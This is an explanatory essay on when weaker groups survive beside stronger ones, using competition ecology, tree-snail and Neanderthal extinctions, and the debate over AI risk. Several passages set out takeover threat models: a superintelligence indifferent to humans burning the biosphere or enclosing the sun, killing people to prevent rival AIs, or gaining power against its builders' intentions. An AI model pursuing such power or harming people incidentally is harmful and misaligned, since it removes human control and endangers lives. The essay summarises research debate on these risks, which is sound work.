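# When weaker groups survive alongside powerful agents whose goals partly differ from theirs

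## The question, the parties and what counts as coexistence

Researchers in ecology, the history of conquest and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) study coexistence between parties of very unequal power. They try to explain why a group that would lose an all-out conflict sometimes survives beside the group that would win it. Humans have wiped out some species and some peoples but live beside many others that they could destroy, so a gap in power alone cannot determine whether the weaker group survives.

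The number of horses, for example, fell sharply once people had cars, as the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the horses that remain are here because some people like having them around. People could have got rid of horses just as easily before the car, but they had more use for them then.

Researchers now ask the same question about AI, because future systems may far exceed human abilities while sharing only some human goals. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) grants that the strong have often preyed on the weak, from Viking raiders to feudal lords, but argues that an immensely strong AI with no regard for humans might still have reasons to leave them alive. A lord who collects tribute every year, for example, needs serfs who will be alive next year. The serfs still fare badly under this arrangement,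 so "survival" needs to be defined carefully.

### The parties and their aims

The strong party is the agent or group that would win an all-out conflict, and the weak party is the one that would lose. Either can consist of many members who disagree with one another. Humans, for example, are the planet's dominant species even though no group planned a human conquest of it and, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, no single human group rules the world.

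In AI research, alignment is roughly the match between an AI system's goals and what people want from it. Partial alignment means that the strong party's goals only partly overlap with the weak party's interests. Most relations between unequal groups are of this kind.

Indifference means giving no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to the weak party. The AI in Thompson's model is indifferent in this sense. Its goal is to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and humans happen to own the zinc. Indifference can be as deadly as hostility. Soares quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI-safety researcher, as saying that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

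By-product harm is damage that the strong party does while pursuing something else. The current mass extinction of species is largely of this kind. Bengio and colleagues observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that human activity is causing it although nobody set out to. Soares gives an AI example, in which a system encloses the sun to capture its energy and the Earth freezes over. An indifferent party has no reason to avoid such harm. A party that does care may still cause it if it cares more about its other goals than about the victims. Many people who are fond of wildlife harm it in this way.

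### Two ways alignment can be partial

A strong party can care too little about the weak party, or it can care about slightly the wrong thing. For example, a government might fully respect the wishes of a forest people inside its borders but pay for only two rangers to guard a territory the size of Belgium. More money would fix that policy. Or the government might spend lavishly on the people's health by moving them all to a town with a hospital, and more money would then make things worse.

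A formula makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the strong party ranks outcomes by

U = A + wH

where A stands for its other aims, H for how well the weak party fares by its own standards, and w for the weight the strong party gives to that. Too little concern means a small w. The weak party may still do well in that case, provided that sparing it costs very little of A. Misdirected concern means that the formula contains some other quantity in place of H, one that agrees with H in familiar circumstances and departs from it elsewhere. A low price for keeping the weak party safe then gives much less comfort, since the strong party is not quite trying to keep it safe.

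In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that getting some human values into a machine is not the same as getting all of them in at a low weight. They imagine a superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task) that holds every human value except a taste for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. They do not expect that outcome, because they think engineers good enough to come so close would almost surely be able to stop the system and finish the job.

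The size of the error also matters. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. It is misaligned, strictly speaking, but it gives nobody much reason to fear for humanity. Thorstad argues that the dangerous cases involve much bigger errors. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI sees far less wrong with stripping humans of power than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss to humans. In the formula, underweighting means that w is much too small, and swamping means that A can grow large enough to outweigh the loss to humans even when w is reasonable.

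Thorstad objects that the usual evidence shows only that small errors happen. One experimental agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests, but it was a very simple system and its mistake was far from catastrophic. This would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares, who think good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system will do once it is much smarter and has vastly more options, because that is when two similar goals lead to different actions. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether errors shrink or grow as systems become more capable.

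### Survival, self-rule and flourishing

People who argue about whether a weak party would "survive" often have different outcomes in mind. Bare survival means that some members remain alive and the group continues. A group may also keep its land and self-rule, living where it chose to live and making its own decisions. And it may flourish, meaning that its members' lives go well by their own standards and the group remains free to develop.

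*Marine conservation palaeobiology*, a review of what fossils can teach about present threats to sea life, distinguishes extinction, the total disappearance of a species, from extirpation, its disappearance from one place while it survives elsewhere. For example, harvesting wiped out many, but not all, populations of a large limpet along Mexico's coast. A people that an empire removes from its homeland and resettles has suffered something like extirpation, surviving but losing nearly everything else.

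A group can govern itself even when its survival is not secure, so the three outcomes are not stages that must be reached in order. Survival International, an Indigenous rights organisation, estimates that at least 196 peoples in ten countries live without contact with outsiders, according to Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025). These peoples run their own affairs on their own land, but the organisation warns that half of the groups could be gone within ten years unless governments and companies act. That figure comes from a campaigning body and is more a warning than a measurement, but the danger is real. Logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, by the same survey's count, which CBS News reported in *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*. Serfs were in roughly the opposite position, since their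 lord had an interest in keeping them alive but none in letting them govern themselves.

With AI, the borderline cases are stranger. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, considers an AI that cares very slightly about people and keeps them alive in a shelter while its industry boils the oceans. Those people would merely survive. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires people against their will into someone else entirely, and as extinction only if a takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. Soares likewise does not count it as survival if an AI replaces humans with an "improved" copy. An estimate of the probability of human survival means little unless the forecaster has decided how to count such cases.

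People also weigh the outcomes differently. Soares cares most about whether humanity gets to fill the universe with good lives, and says the odds of a small leftover future, perhaps on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer", matter little by comparison. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. Both can be right about their own concerns, so "humans might survive" will mean quite different things to them.

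### Stable coexistence and slow decline

Stable coexistence means that the weaker group persists and recovers after setbacks. A group that is alive today may already be dying out. Ecologists have studied this distinction closely but still don't agree on one definition of coexistence. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) compares the possibilities to a ball on a landscape. A ball balanced on a hilltop will stay there if nothing touches it, and species can share a habitat in the same precarious way. A ball in a shallow dip returns after a small push but not after a large one. If every slope leads back to a place where all the species survive, the community can recover even from large disturbances. A ball that is still rolling represents a community that is still changing, where a species counted as present may be heading for extinction.

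One common test of coexistence is whether a species can increase from very low numbers while its competitors are at their usual strength. The formulas for this come from competition theory, but the idea also applies to human groups. For a people struck by repeated epidemics, the test is whether it recovers after each one or declines a little further.

Species in gradual decline would probably seem to be coping to anyone who watched only the early years. In *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, Halley and Pimm (2023) study extinction debt, the losses that past damage has made likely but that have not happened yet. Forest fragments of 1 to 100 square kilometres have lost half their species within decades. Areas about a thousand times larger or more, which rising seas cut off in the Pleistocene, seem to have taken some 10,000 years to lose the same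 share. Halley and Pimm also used a computer model, with starting figures from Brazilian forest birds and British wild birds, to compare sudden loss of habitat with gradual loss of numbers. After a sudden loss, many species vanished quickly and others followed slowly. Under gradual decline, few species went extinct at first, and then the extinction rate climbed exponentially.

A strong party's goodwill can be lasting and still be too small. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of AI systems that compete to replicate, in which some activity helps humans and the rest serves only the AI's own growth. They ask separately whether helpful behaviour emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for humans to survive. For AI that can outgrow humanity without human help, the share of helpful activity must exceed

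f = (b₋ − g/L) / (b₊ + b₋)

Here b₊ is the boost that helpful AI activity gives to human population growth, b₋ is the harm that self-serving activity does to it, g is the rate at which humans would grow without AI, and L is the maximum influence AI can have once it vastly outnumbers people. If the boost and the harm are equal and g is much smaller than L, the threshold is one half. An AI population that permanently devoted 40% of its activity to helping humans would still outlast them, while at 60% both populations would grow. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the relation the model assumes between AI activity and human numbers, and "alignment" here refers to behaviour, not motives. But the model does show that the alignment required can be well short of perfect and still be demanding.

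### The dispute about advanced AI

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error and get an excellent result. They deny the view, which critics sometimes attribute to them, that only a perfectly aligned AI would spare humanity. But they claim that the "partial alignment" today's methods might yield would probably still be catastrophic. Acting kindly 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% kind, and such an AI may have no inclination to set aside even a small share of the future for people.

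Others think that a slight concern for humans could well be enough to keep many of them alive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued this in reply to Soares, reasoning that sparing humans would use almost none of a powerful AI's resources. Greenblatt argues along similar lines. But both think that a takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against their builders' intentions, could kill billions, and Greenblatt stresses that the survivors would have lost control of their future.

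Carlsmith's question concerns the period before any takeover. For Carlsmith, solving the alignment problem means building superintelligent agents and becoming able to draw safely on their main benefits, without losing control. "Complete alignment" is a much higher standard: the AI would fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith doubts that this is necessary. The argument that it is necessary depends on assuming that nothing can contain or correct a superintelligence once it has long-term goals, so that it pursues any flaw in those goals without limit. Carlsmith does not take this for granted, and hopes that limits on an AI's options, rule-like scruples such as honesty, and a continuing ability to shut it down can each help keep an AI with imperfect values safe. So someone might agree with Carlsmith that imperfect values are good enough while humans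 can still correct the AI, and with Yudkowsky and Soares that they are not good enough once humans no longer can.

### Why look to ecology and history

No one has observed humans living beside a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from other unequal pairs. Ecology has many, along with experiments and a general theory of when a weaker competitor persists. *Toward a Theory of Coexistence in Shared Social-Ecological Systems* applies that theory to rival groups of people in the salmon fisheries of Cook Inlet, Alaska. Bengio and colleagues think invasive species are a better guide to AI than predators are, because predators and their prey live differently, whereas developers design AI to do what people do.

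The main limit of ecology is that species do not plan or bargain. A weed cannot agree to leave part of a meadow alone, and it does not uproot a seedling today because the seedling might become a rival later. Soares gives this kind of reason for an AI to kill humans, since humans who built one superintelligence could build another. Foresight can therefore help the weaker party or lead to its destruction, and ecological theory is little help in predicting which.

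Human history includes treaties, threats, broken promises and pre-emptive wars. As Bengio and colleagues say, large imbalances of power between human groups have mostly turned out badly for the weaker side. This history is a limited guide to AI because both sides were always human. Even a brutal conqueror knew what hunger and grief were, and could sometimes be moved by an appeal to them. Yudkowsky and Soares write that people share "an enormous reef of values" which they rarely notice, and an AI might lack it. If so, the cases in which conquerors relented are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Some of the cruelty may not carry over either, because conquerors were also driven by human vengefulness and a need for farmland.

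## Competition for the same resources

One species can eliminate another without attacking it, by using so much of the limited resources both need that the other has too little to live on. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition since the 1920s, and their theory specifies exactly when the weaker species survives. The best-known experiments behind the theory used single-celled animals in glass tubes.

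### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Gause described growing two related species, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in small tubes of salt solution. He started each shared tube with 20 animals of each species and fed them bacteria that could not multiply in the solution. Every day he spun the tubes in a centrifuge to make the animals sink, then drew off the old liquid and added fresh bacteria. Food therefore arrived at a constant rate, and waste never built up enough to stop growth.

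Alone, each species multiplied until it was eating nearly all the food supplied, and then its population held steady. Gause measured the populations by total cell volume because *P. caudatum* is the larger animal. On the smaller of two food supplies, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. In a shared tube, both grew for the first five days on food that neither was yet using, and *P. caudatum* at first did slightly better than it did alone. By the fifth day the tube held about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. One unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 65 + 25 × 1.64 = 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that the food could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank, and *P. aurelia* gradually replaced *P. caudatum* completely.

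The winner outcompeted its rival without a weapon, by multiplying faster and turning the same food into more living matter. This was apparently because it could better tolerate the waste products of the bacteria.

Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion. The resulting principle holds that two species with identical needs cannot go on living in the same place. Gause still expected similar species to persist in nature, because a natural habitat contains many niches, or ways of making a living, and a species that loses in one may win in another. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum* survived beside a different relative, *P. bursaria*. *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast, while the other two species fed mainly on floating bacteria.

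Gause also found that the strength of competition depends on the conditions. In tubes with almost no oxygen, one kind of yeast slowed the growth of a second kind about three times as much as an equal volume of the second kind did. With slightly more air, the ratio fell to 1.25. Both yeasts stopped growing when alcohol built up, and the first yeast produced less alcohol when it had more air.

### The conditions for survival

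Gause compared these results with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra had published independently in the 1920s. The Lotka-Volterra model assumes that every extra member of either party slows the growth of both. If W is the number of the weak and S the number of the strong, the growth rates per head are

weak: r(1 − aW − bS)

strong: R(1 − AS − BW)

Here r and R are the rates at which the two parties would grow without crowding, and a and A measure how much each party slows its own growth. The letter b measures how much each member of the strong party slows the weak party's growth, and B measures how much each member of the weak party slows the strong party's growth.

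To find out whether the weak can persist, ecologists calculate their invasion growth rate, which is how fast they would grow if only a handful were left and the strong were at full numbers. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, go through the steps. With almost no weak members present, the strong stop growing when S reaches 1/A. Putting that number into the equation for the weak, with W at zero, gives

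r(1 − b/A)

This is positive when b is smaller than A, so the weak recover from near-extinction only if each member of the strong party slows its own side's growth more than it slows the growth of the weak. Ecologists call a party's slowing of its own growth self-limitation. The strong therefore have to stop growing before they use up the room the weak need.

The ecologist Peter Chesson restated the test in terms of two quantities. One is resource overlap, ρ, which runs from 0 for parties that do not affect each other to 1 for parties that hold back each other as much as themselves. The other is the strong party's competitive advantage, k, the ratio of the two parties' competitive abilities:

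ρ = √(bB / aA)

k = √(ab / AB)

Both groups persist if k, the ratio of their competitive abilities, lies between ρ, their overlap in resource use, and 1/ρ. At an overlap of 0.9, the weaker group dies out if the stronger one is more than about 11% better at competing. At 0.5, the weaker group survives if its disadvantage is less than twofold, and at 0.1 if it is less than tenfold. To survive a thousandfold disadvantage, it needs an overlap below 0.001.

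An example shows what these numbers mean in practice. Let each party's effect on itself be 1, so that each would settle at a population of 1 if it lived alone. Suppose the strong affect the weak by 0.8 and the weak affect the strong by only 0.05. The overlap is then 0.2 and the strong party's advantage is 4, which is below the limit of 5. The weak settle at

W = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21

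or 21% of their former number, while the strong keep 99% of theirs. If the effect of the strong on the weak rises from 0.8 to 1.05, the advantage becomes about 4.6 and the limit falls to about 4.4. The weak then vanish. A modest increase in pressure has taken them from a fifth of their old numbers to none.

Even a thousandfold disadvantage does not by itself eliminate the weak party if it arises mainly because the weak hardly affect the strong. The weak party's survival depends on whether the strong limit themselves more than they limit the weak. Multiplying ρ by k gives b/A, and the weak party's effect on the strong cancels out. In the example, suppose that this effect falls a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005. The strong party's advantage rises from 4 to 40, but the overlap falls from 0.2 to 0.02, so the weak still settle at 20% of their former number.

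### What makes the strong limit themselves

The most familiar limit on a powerful group's growth is a shortage of resources. In *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*, Cui, Marsland and Mehta (2024) derive the rule for when two species that share two resources can coexist. Each species must use relatively more of the resource that matters more to its own growth. For example, suppose the strong mainly need grazing land and the weak mainly need fish. If the strong mainly use up grazing land, they run short of it while the weak still have fish. But if they also ruin the fishing, the shortage can limit the weak before it limits the strong.

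Factors other than food can also limit a species. Clark and colleagues explain that diseases and predators that specialise in one species multiply as it becomes common, which holds it back and gives rare species a chance to grow. Variation between years can have a similar effect if the two parties do well at different times. In a large class of models, the number of species that can coexist at a steady level cannot exceed the number of separate factors that limit them, but those factors can include enemies and seasons.

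Song and colleagues show that a weaker competitor often can't make itself safer by becoming a little more different from a stronger one, because the same change usually alters both overlap and competitive advantage. When one of two identical species becomes slightly different, the gap in competitive ability grows in proportion to the difference, but overlap falls only in proportion to the square of the difference. If the difference is made ten times smaller, the gap shrinks tenfold while the reduction in overlap shrinks a hundredfold. For nearly identical species, the gap therefore outweighs the reduction in overlap. In these models, two species usually can't persist together if they differ slightly. They can if they differ substantially or, precariously, if they are exactly equal.

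### Recovery and slow decline

If we picture a ball on a landscape, a steady state is any place where the ball can rest. The shallow dip is a local attractor. If every slope leads back to survival, the survival state is a global attractor. The 21% state in the example with 0.8 is a global attractor, so even if an epidemic killed all but one in a thousand of the weaker group, the survivors' descendants would eventually return to 21%.

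Real populations may not be so resilient. Many grow only above some minimum size, perhaps because isolated individuals cannot find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Clark and colleagues point out that it rules out a global attractor, a state that the populations approach from any starting point. A group with an Allee effect can recover from ordinary losses for centuries and then fail to recover from one unusually bad year, even though the strong party's behavior has not changed.

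The opposite mistake is to take a slow decline for a steady state. Clark and colleagues call the state of a system that has not yet settled transient. In the example with 1.05, once few of the weaker group remained, they would shrink at only 5% of the rate at which they could otherwise grow. If they could grow by 2% a year without competition, they would shrink by 0.1% a year and take almost 700 years to halve, so someone who observed them twice in a lifetime would conclude that the two groups were coexisting.

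The invasion test is also less reliable with more than two competitors. If two competitors both have positive invasion growth rates, that is good evidence of lasting coexistence. With three or more, positive rates are not enough, because one competitor's arrival may cause the loss of another. A weak party that could survive alongside either of two strong ones might therefore not survive alongside both.

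### Testing the theory on fruit flies

Researchers often use short experiments to estimate species' overlap and competitive ability, then infer which species will persist. They have rarely checked these forecasts over many generations. Terry (2024) did so in *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction*, using two fruit fly species from the Australian rainforest, a highland one that prefers cool conditions and a lowland one that copes better with heat.

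Each vial began with three female and two male highland flies at 24°C, and Terry raised the temperature by 0.4°C every generation. Terry added small groups of lowland flies to half of the vials at intervals, and also compared a steady rise with an erratic one. Each of the four combinations had 60 populations, which Terry followed for ten generations. By then, nearly all the highland populations had died out.

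With competition and steady warming, the highland flies died out at generation 6.07 on average. Without competitors they lasted until generation 7.55, so competition hastened extinction by about one and a half generations. The theory had predicted that coexistence would end at generation 8.04. Its prediction was closer under erratic warming, at 6.57 against an observed 5.77. It also correctly indicated that competition and erratic temperatures together would do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

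An error of two generations equals 0.8°C, which Terry compares to several decades of warming under most climate scenarios. Under steady warming, the flies disappeared on average at the temperature where the fitted model most strongly supported coexistence. One likely reason is that the equations treat populations as large and smoothly changing, whereas a vial that still had highland flies held about 20 females on average. A run of bad luck could wipe them out, and no flies from elsewhere could restart the colony. A direct simulation that included such chance events predicted 6.29 generations, much closer to the observed result, although it underestimated the effect of competition.

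The conditions also favoured the theory. Terry had a complete count of the flies in every vial, and used the same experiment both to fit the model and to test it. Leaving out the main test group when fitting the model gave a similar forecast, but with more uncertainty. The result supports using the theory as a guide to which pressures matter and roughly when they become fatal, but it doesn't show that a small, weak party is safe just because it satisfies the inequality.

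### Objections to expecting exclusion

In *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) accept that two species with identical needs cannot coexist, but argue that this tells us little about nature. They think ecologists ask the wrong question when they treat exclusion as the normal outcome and look for a special explanation whenever species live together, because species live together almost everywhere.

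Simha and colleagues also looked at a sample of recent studies that tested pairs of species against the coexistence criteria. In the median study, only 37.5% of the pairs passed, and the most common result was that no pairs passed. Either many wild species are dying out, or the tests leave out much of what keeps them alive. Simha and colleagues suspect the tests are incomplete. They usually put two species together in uniform conditions and measure how they harm each other. There has been far less research on how species help each other.

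Simha and colleagues attribute this bias partly to politics. Darwin took the idea of a struggle for existence from Thomas Malthus's writing on human population, and Gause named the model's coefficients after Darwin's phrase. In 1960 the ecologist Garrett Hardin defended competitive exclusion by comparing it to business, where he said unrestrained competition leaves one victor. Simha and colleagues instead propose a "coexistence principle", under which the survival of many species together is unsurprising and researchers try to explain exclusion.

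The history may explain why ecologists went looking for competition, but it has no bearing on whether *P. aurelia* replaced *P. caudatum*. Chesson's condition sets out when weaker competitors survive, so it does not assume that they will lose. The mismatch with nature is the more serious objection. Few documented extinctions have come from competition alone, and anyone who argues from ecology that a superior competitor will normally eliminate an inferior one is relying on the part of the theory that fits the field evidence worst. Still, the species we see together today are the ones that have lasted so far, so their coexistence is weaker evidence of what happens when a new and very different competitor arrives.

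### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Modern humans were once that new competitor for Neanderthals, who had lived in Eurasia for at least 300,000 years and disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological sites and dates with simulations of the ancient climate and found that the two groups used similar niches. If their niches overlapped that much, even a small competitive advantage could have been enough for modern humans to displace Neanderthals.

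*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds culture to the Lotka-Volterra equations. In the model, a larger population is more likely to innovate, and a more advanced culture lets the same land support more people. A small group of modern humans could therefore displace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural lead was big enough, as Popular Archaeology reported.

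Modern humans could have gained their lead over Neanderthals without having better brains. In *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) extended the model across space and examined the case in which the two species learned and reproduced equally well. Depending on its history, each species could exist either as a small population with few skilled members or as a large one with many. If modern humans have reached the large state while Neanderthals remain in the small one, and the land therefore supports twice as many modern humans as Neanderthals, the Neanderthals survive only if each modern human competes with them less than half as strongly as another Neanderthal does.

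In some versions of this model, modern humans arrive in two waves. They first spread thinly among the Neanderthals, because competition is weak enough to let them in. The two groups may coexist for a long time, but a cultural difference that arises when one side acquires a skill can later set off a second wave that replaces the Neanderthals.

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. They simulated Europe as a fixed number of territories, each with one band of hunter-gatherers. At each step, a randomly chosen band died out and a copy of another randomly chosen band took its place. Occasionally, a band of modern humans from Africa had a chance to settle. Neither species had an advantage over the other, but the Neanderthals always disappeared,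 because more modern humans could come from Africa if those in Europe died out, while no Neanderthals were left to replace their last band.

Chance and migration alone could also plausibly have replaced the Neanderthals quickly enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 12,000 years, and considered a Europe that could support 5,000 people in bands of 50. In that case, chance and migration would be fast enough if a territory changed hands at least about once in 500 years. Many of the simulated replacements also looked like a steady advance by modern humans, particularly near the end, even though only chance and migration drove them. In Chesson's terms, the two species' niches overlapped completely and they were equally good competitors, so nothing helped the Neanderthals recover when their numbers fell.

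According to Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, a 2020 simulation by the climate scientist Axel Timmermann showed that only competition, not abrupt climate change or interbreeding, could explain why Neanderthals disappeared so quickly, between about 43,000 and 38,000 years ago. Wakano and colleagues also doubt that climate was the main cause, since Neanderthal numbers had repeatedly recovered from earlier cold periods. But Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that Neanderthal populations may have been so small that inbreeding, Allee effects and chance were enough to cause their extinction without any competition from modern humans.

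These models cannot all be right about what was necessary, and we cannot tell which one is right just from the Neanderthals' disappearance. Kolodny and Feldman argue that the evidence can be explained without assuming modern humans had an advantage, though they do not rule one out. The Neanderthals are therefore a better example of how vulnerable a small population is when it shares nearly all its needs with a larger one that can keep sending newcomers. They are a poor example of a cleverer species inevitably displacing a less clever one.

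### Survival by interbreeding

Many people today are partly descended from Neanderthals and carry some of their DNA. ASU Now's *Archeologists investigate Ice Age hominins' adaptability to climate change* describes modelling by the archaeologist Michael Barton, which suggests that modern humans, who were more numerous, slowly absorbed Neanderthals until Neanderthals were no longer a recognisable population. Both groups had adapted to harsh conditions by changing how they lived and moved. Barton thinks this success made Neanderthals more vulnerable to disappearing as a separate group but also ensured that some of their genes survived.

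*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) treats the disappearance as the result of repeated small immigrations from a practically unlimited population of modern humans. If newcomers make up 5% of a community each time and everyone interbreeds, the Neanderthal share of its ancestry halves after about 14 rounds and is below 8% after 50. A group can go extinct this way without a famine or a massacre, and the people living through it may not notice.

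Whether absorption counts as survival depends on what was supposed to survive. The genes and some family lines continued, but the group and any way of life unique to it did not. Absorption also requires that the two groups can have children together, so it is of little use to a weaker group whose powerful neighbour is a different kind of thing.

### Technology and planning

The equations treat overlap as fixed, which is reasonable for *Paramecium* over a few weeks but much less so for a party that invents things. In the earlier example, where the strong affected the weak by 0.8, an invention that let the same land support 25% more of the strong would eliminate the weak, even though each member of the strong party would do no more harm than before.

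Technology can also open up resources that only the weak had used. Song and colleagues use a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur in which parties compete by using up several resources. In a simple case of this model, the weak live on fish and die out if stocks fall below 30% of their natural level. The strong live mainly on grain, but they also catch fish, half as well as the weak do. On their own, the strong would leave fish stocks at 52% of their natural level. That is enough for a few of the weak to multiply, so the weak survive, and their fishing brings stocks down to 30%. Then better boats let the strong fish 80% as well as the weak. The strong alone now hold stocks down to about 27%, and the weak die out even though they are still better at fishing.

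(These figures assume that both parties need the same amount of food per head, that fish and grain are equally plentiful and nourishing, and that the strong are as good at farming as the weak are at fishing.)

The weak disappear even though they are the better fishers. If fish were the only food, the strong would disappear instead, because they would need stocks of at least 37.5% to survive. Grain keeps their numbers up even when fish are scarce. A party with many sources of supply can therefore use up one of them with little harm to itself, even when someone else depends on that one entirely.

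AI needs electricity, metals and land but no food, so its overlap with people might look small at first. The overlap could grow as the systems found new uses for things that people need, such as farmland or fresh water. AI also overlaps with people in work. Bengio and colleagues compare it with invasive species because developers design it to do what people do. Losing the competition for work would threaten people's survival only where they can't get food without selling their labour.

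Planning can also reduce competition. A fishing nation, unlike a microbe, can set a quota before the stock collapses, and a powerful agent with limited wants may stop expanding long before it runs short of anything. Staying out of some places entirely would also reduce how much its needs overlap with those of weaker groups. But an agent that can plan can also look for a substitute when it runs short, and the nearest one may be a resource that weaker groups live on.

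Competitive advantage is also different from power. In the model it measures only how well a party does when both are crowded, and *P. aurelia* won without being able to harm *P. caudatum* directly. People could easily kill every robin in a garden, but they barely compete with robins because they don't eat the worms robins live on. A powerful party that barely competes with a weaker one could still choose to destroy it, and the Lotka-Volterra equations cannot represent that choice.

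## Harm done as a by-product

A powerful party can also wipe out a weaker one that it does not compete with and has no wish to harm. Tree snails of the family Partulidae were once abundant in French Polynesia, where up to 20 could live on a square metre of ground. In 1974 people brought a predator, the rosy wolf snail, to Tahiti to control the giant African snail, a farm pest. It failed, and ate the tree snails instead. One wolf snail eats about 45 to 52 snails of their size in a year, while a tree snail gives birth to 4 to 41 young, depending on the species. According to Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, at least three-quarters of the tree snail species in the Society Islands, the group that includes Tahiti, disappeared from the wild within a decade.

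People had also been killing tree snails deliberately, but this seems to have had only local effects. A necklace took about 250 shells and a crown about 500, and the biologist Henry Crampton collected some 400,000 snails. The collectors worked in particular places, however, and the necklace makers took only adults. Wolf snails ate snails of every age and spread to all parts of the islands, and nobody monitored them after their release.

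### Why indifference is not neutral

To stay alive, people need breathable air, food, clean water and temperatures within a fairly narrow band, and losing any one of these can kill them. A party that gives people's survival no weight has no reason to keep these conditions in place. If its activities are large enough to change them, they will change as a side effect of whatever else it is trying to do.

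Suppose a weak group depends on ten conditions, and each has a 90% chance of surviving the strong party's activities. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The group has about a one in three chance of keeping all ten conditions, even though each one alone will probably hold. For a 90% chance, each would need to be about 99% likely to hold.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, though, because one cause often affects several of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the strong party's industry stays small, which makes each condition 99% likely to hold, and a 20% chance that it becomes enormous, which makes each only 54% likely. Each condition still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now about 72%. If either all ten held or none did, that chance would be 90%.

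Dependence between the conditions can also lower the chance of survival. Suppose the strong party is certain to remove exactly one of the ten conditions, and is equally likely to pick any of them. Each condition again has a 90% chance of surviving, but the weak are certain to lose something they cannot live without. A 90% chance for each condition is therefore compatible with any overall chance of survival from 0 to 90%. The 35% figure comes from treating the conditions as independent.

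In nature, one kind of damage often leads to another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* that clearing or altering a habitat often lets in invasive species, which can then disrupt food webs and worsen the effects of climate change. When harms are linked in this way, disasters tend to be rarer than a calculation that treats the harms as independent would imply, but more complete, because the weak lose their alternatives at the same time.

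The calculation also treats the weak as passive. People heat their houses and irrigate their fields, so they can live in places their bodies alone could not stand, but only while they have the energy and materials. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the strong party's activities are big enough to put every condition at some risk. An indifferent neighbour with a small workshop is harmless, so to conclude that an indifferent AI would kill people, one also has to argue that it would act on a very large scale.

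### Soares's argument about an indifferent AI

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people and that could achieve more of those goals with more resources. Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another, and Soares argues that the AI could use that energy to pursue its goals slightly better or faster.

Soares thinks that an AI able to take energy from both the sun and living things will burn the biosphere if that yields more energy than collecting it uses, even though living things hold a tiny amount compared with what the sun provides. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. That gain is small, but Soares points out that even a slight speed-up might let the AI's probes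 reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

People would also die if the AI left their bodies alone but enclosed the sun, and it might kill them anyway to stop them from building a rival. Soares therefore thinks more than one reason is enough on its own to expect the same result. But the argument is explicitly about a completely indifferent AI, and when the gain from killing people is so small, a slight reason to spare them could outweigh it.

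Christiano, replying to Soares, called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error and said the climate was a much more important and more plausible danger. An AI economy that grew as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. This version of the argument is stronger because it requires much less of the AI. The AI only has to build a great many factories without considering who else lives nearby, roughly as humans have done to other species. It does not have to be able to dismantle stars or find a use for human bodies.

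### What has ended species

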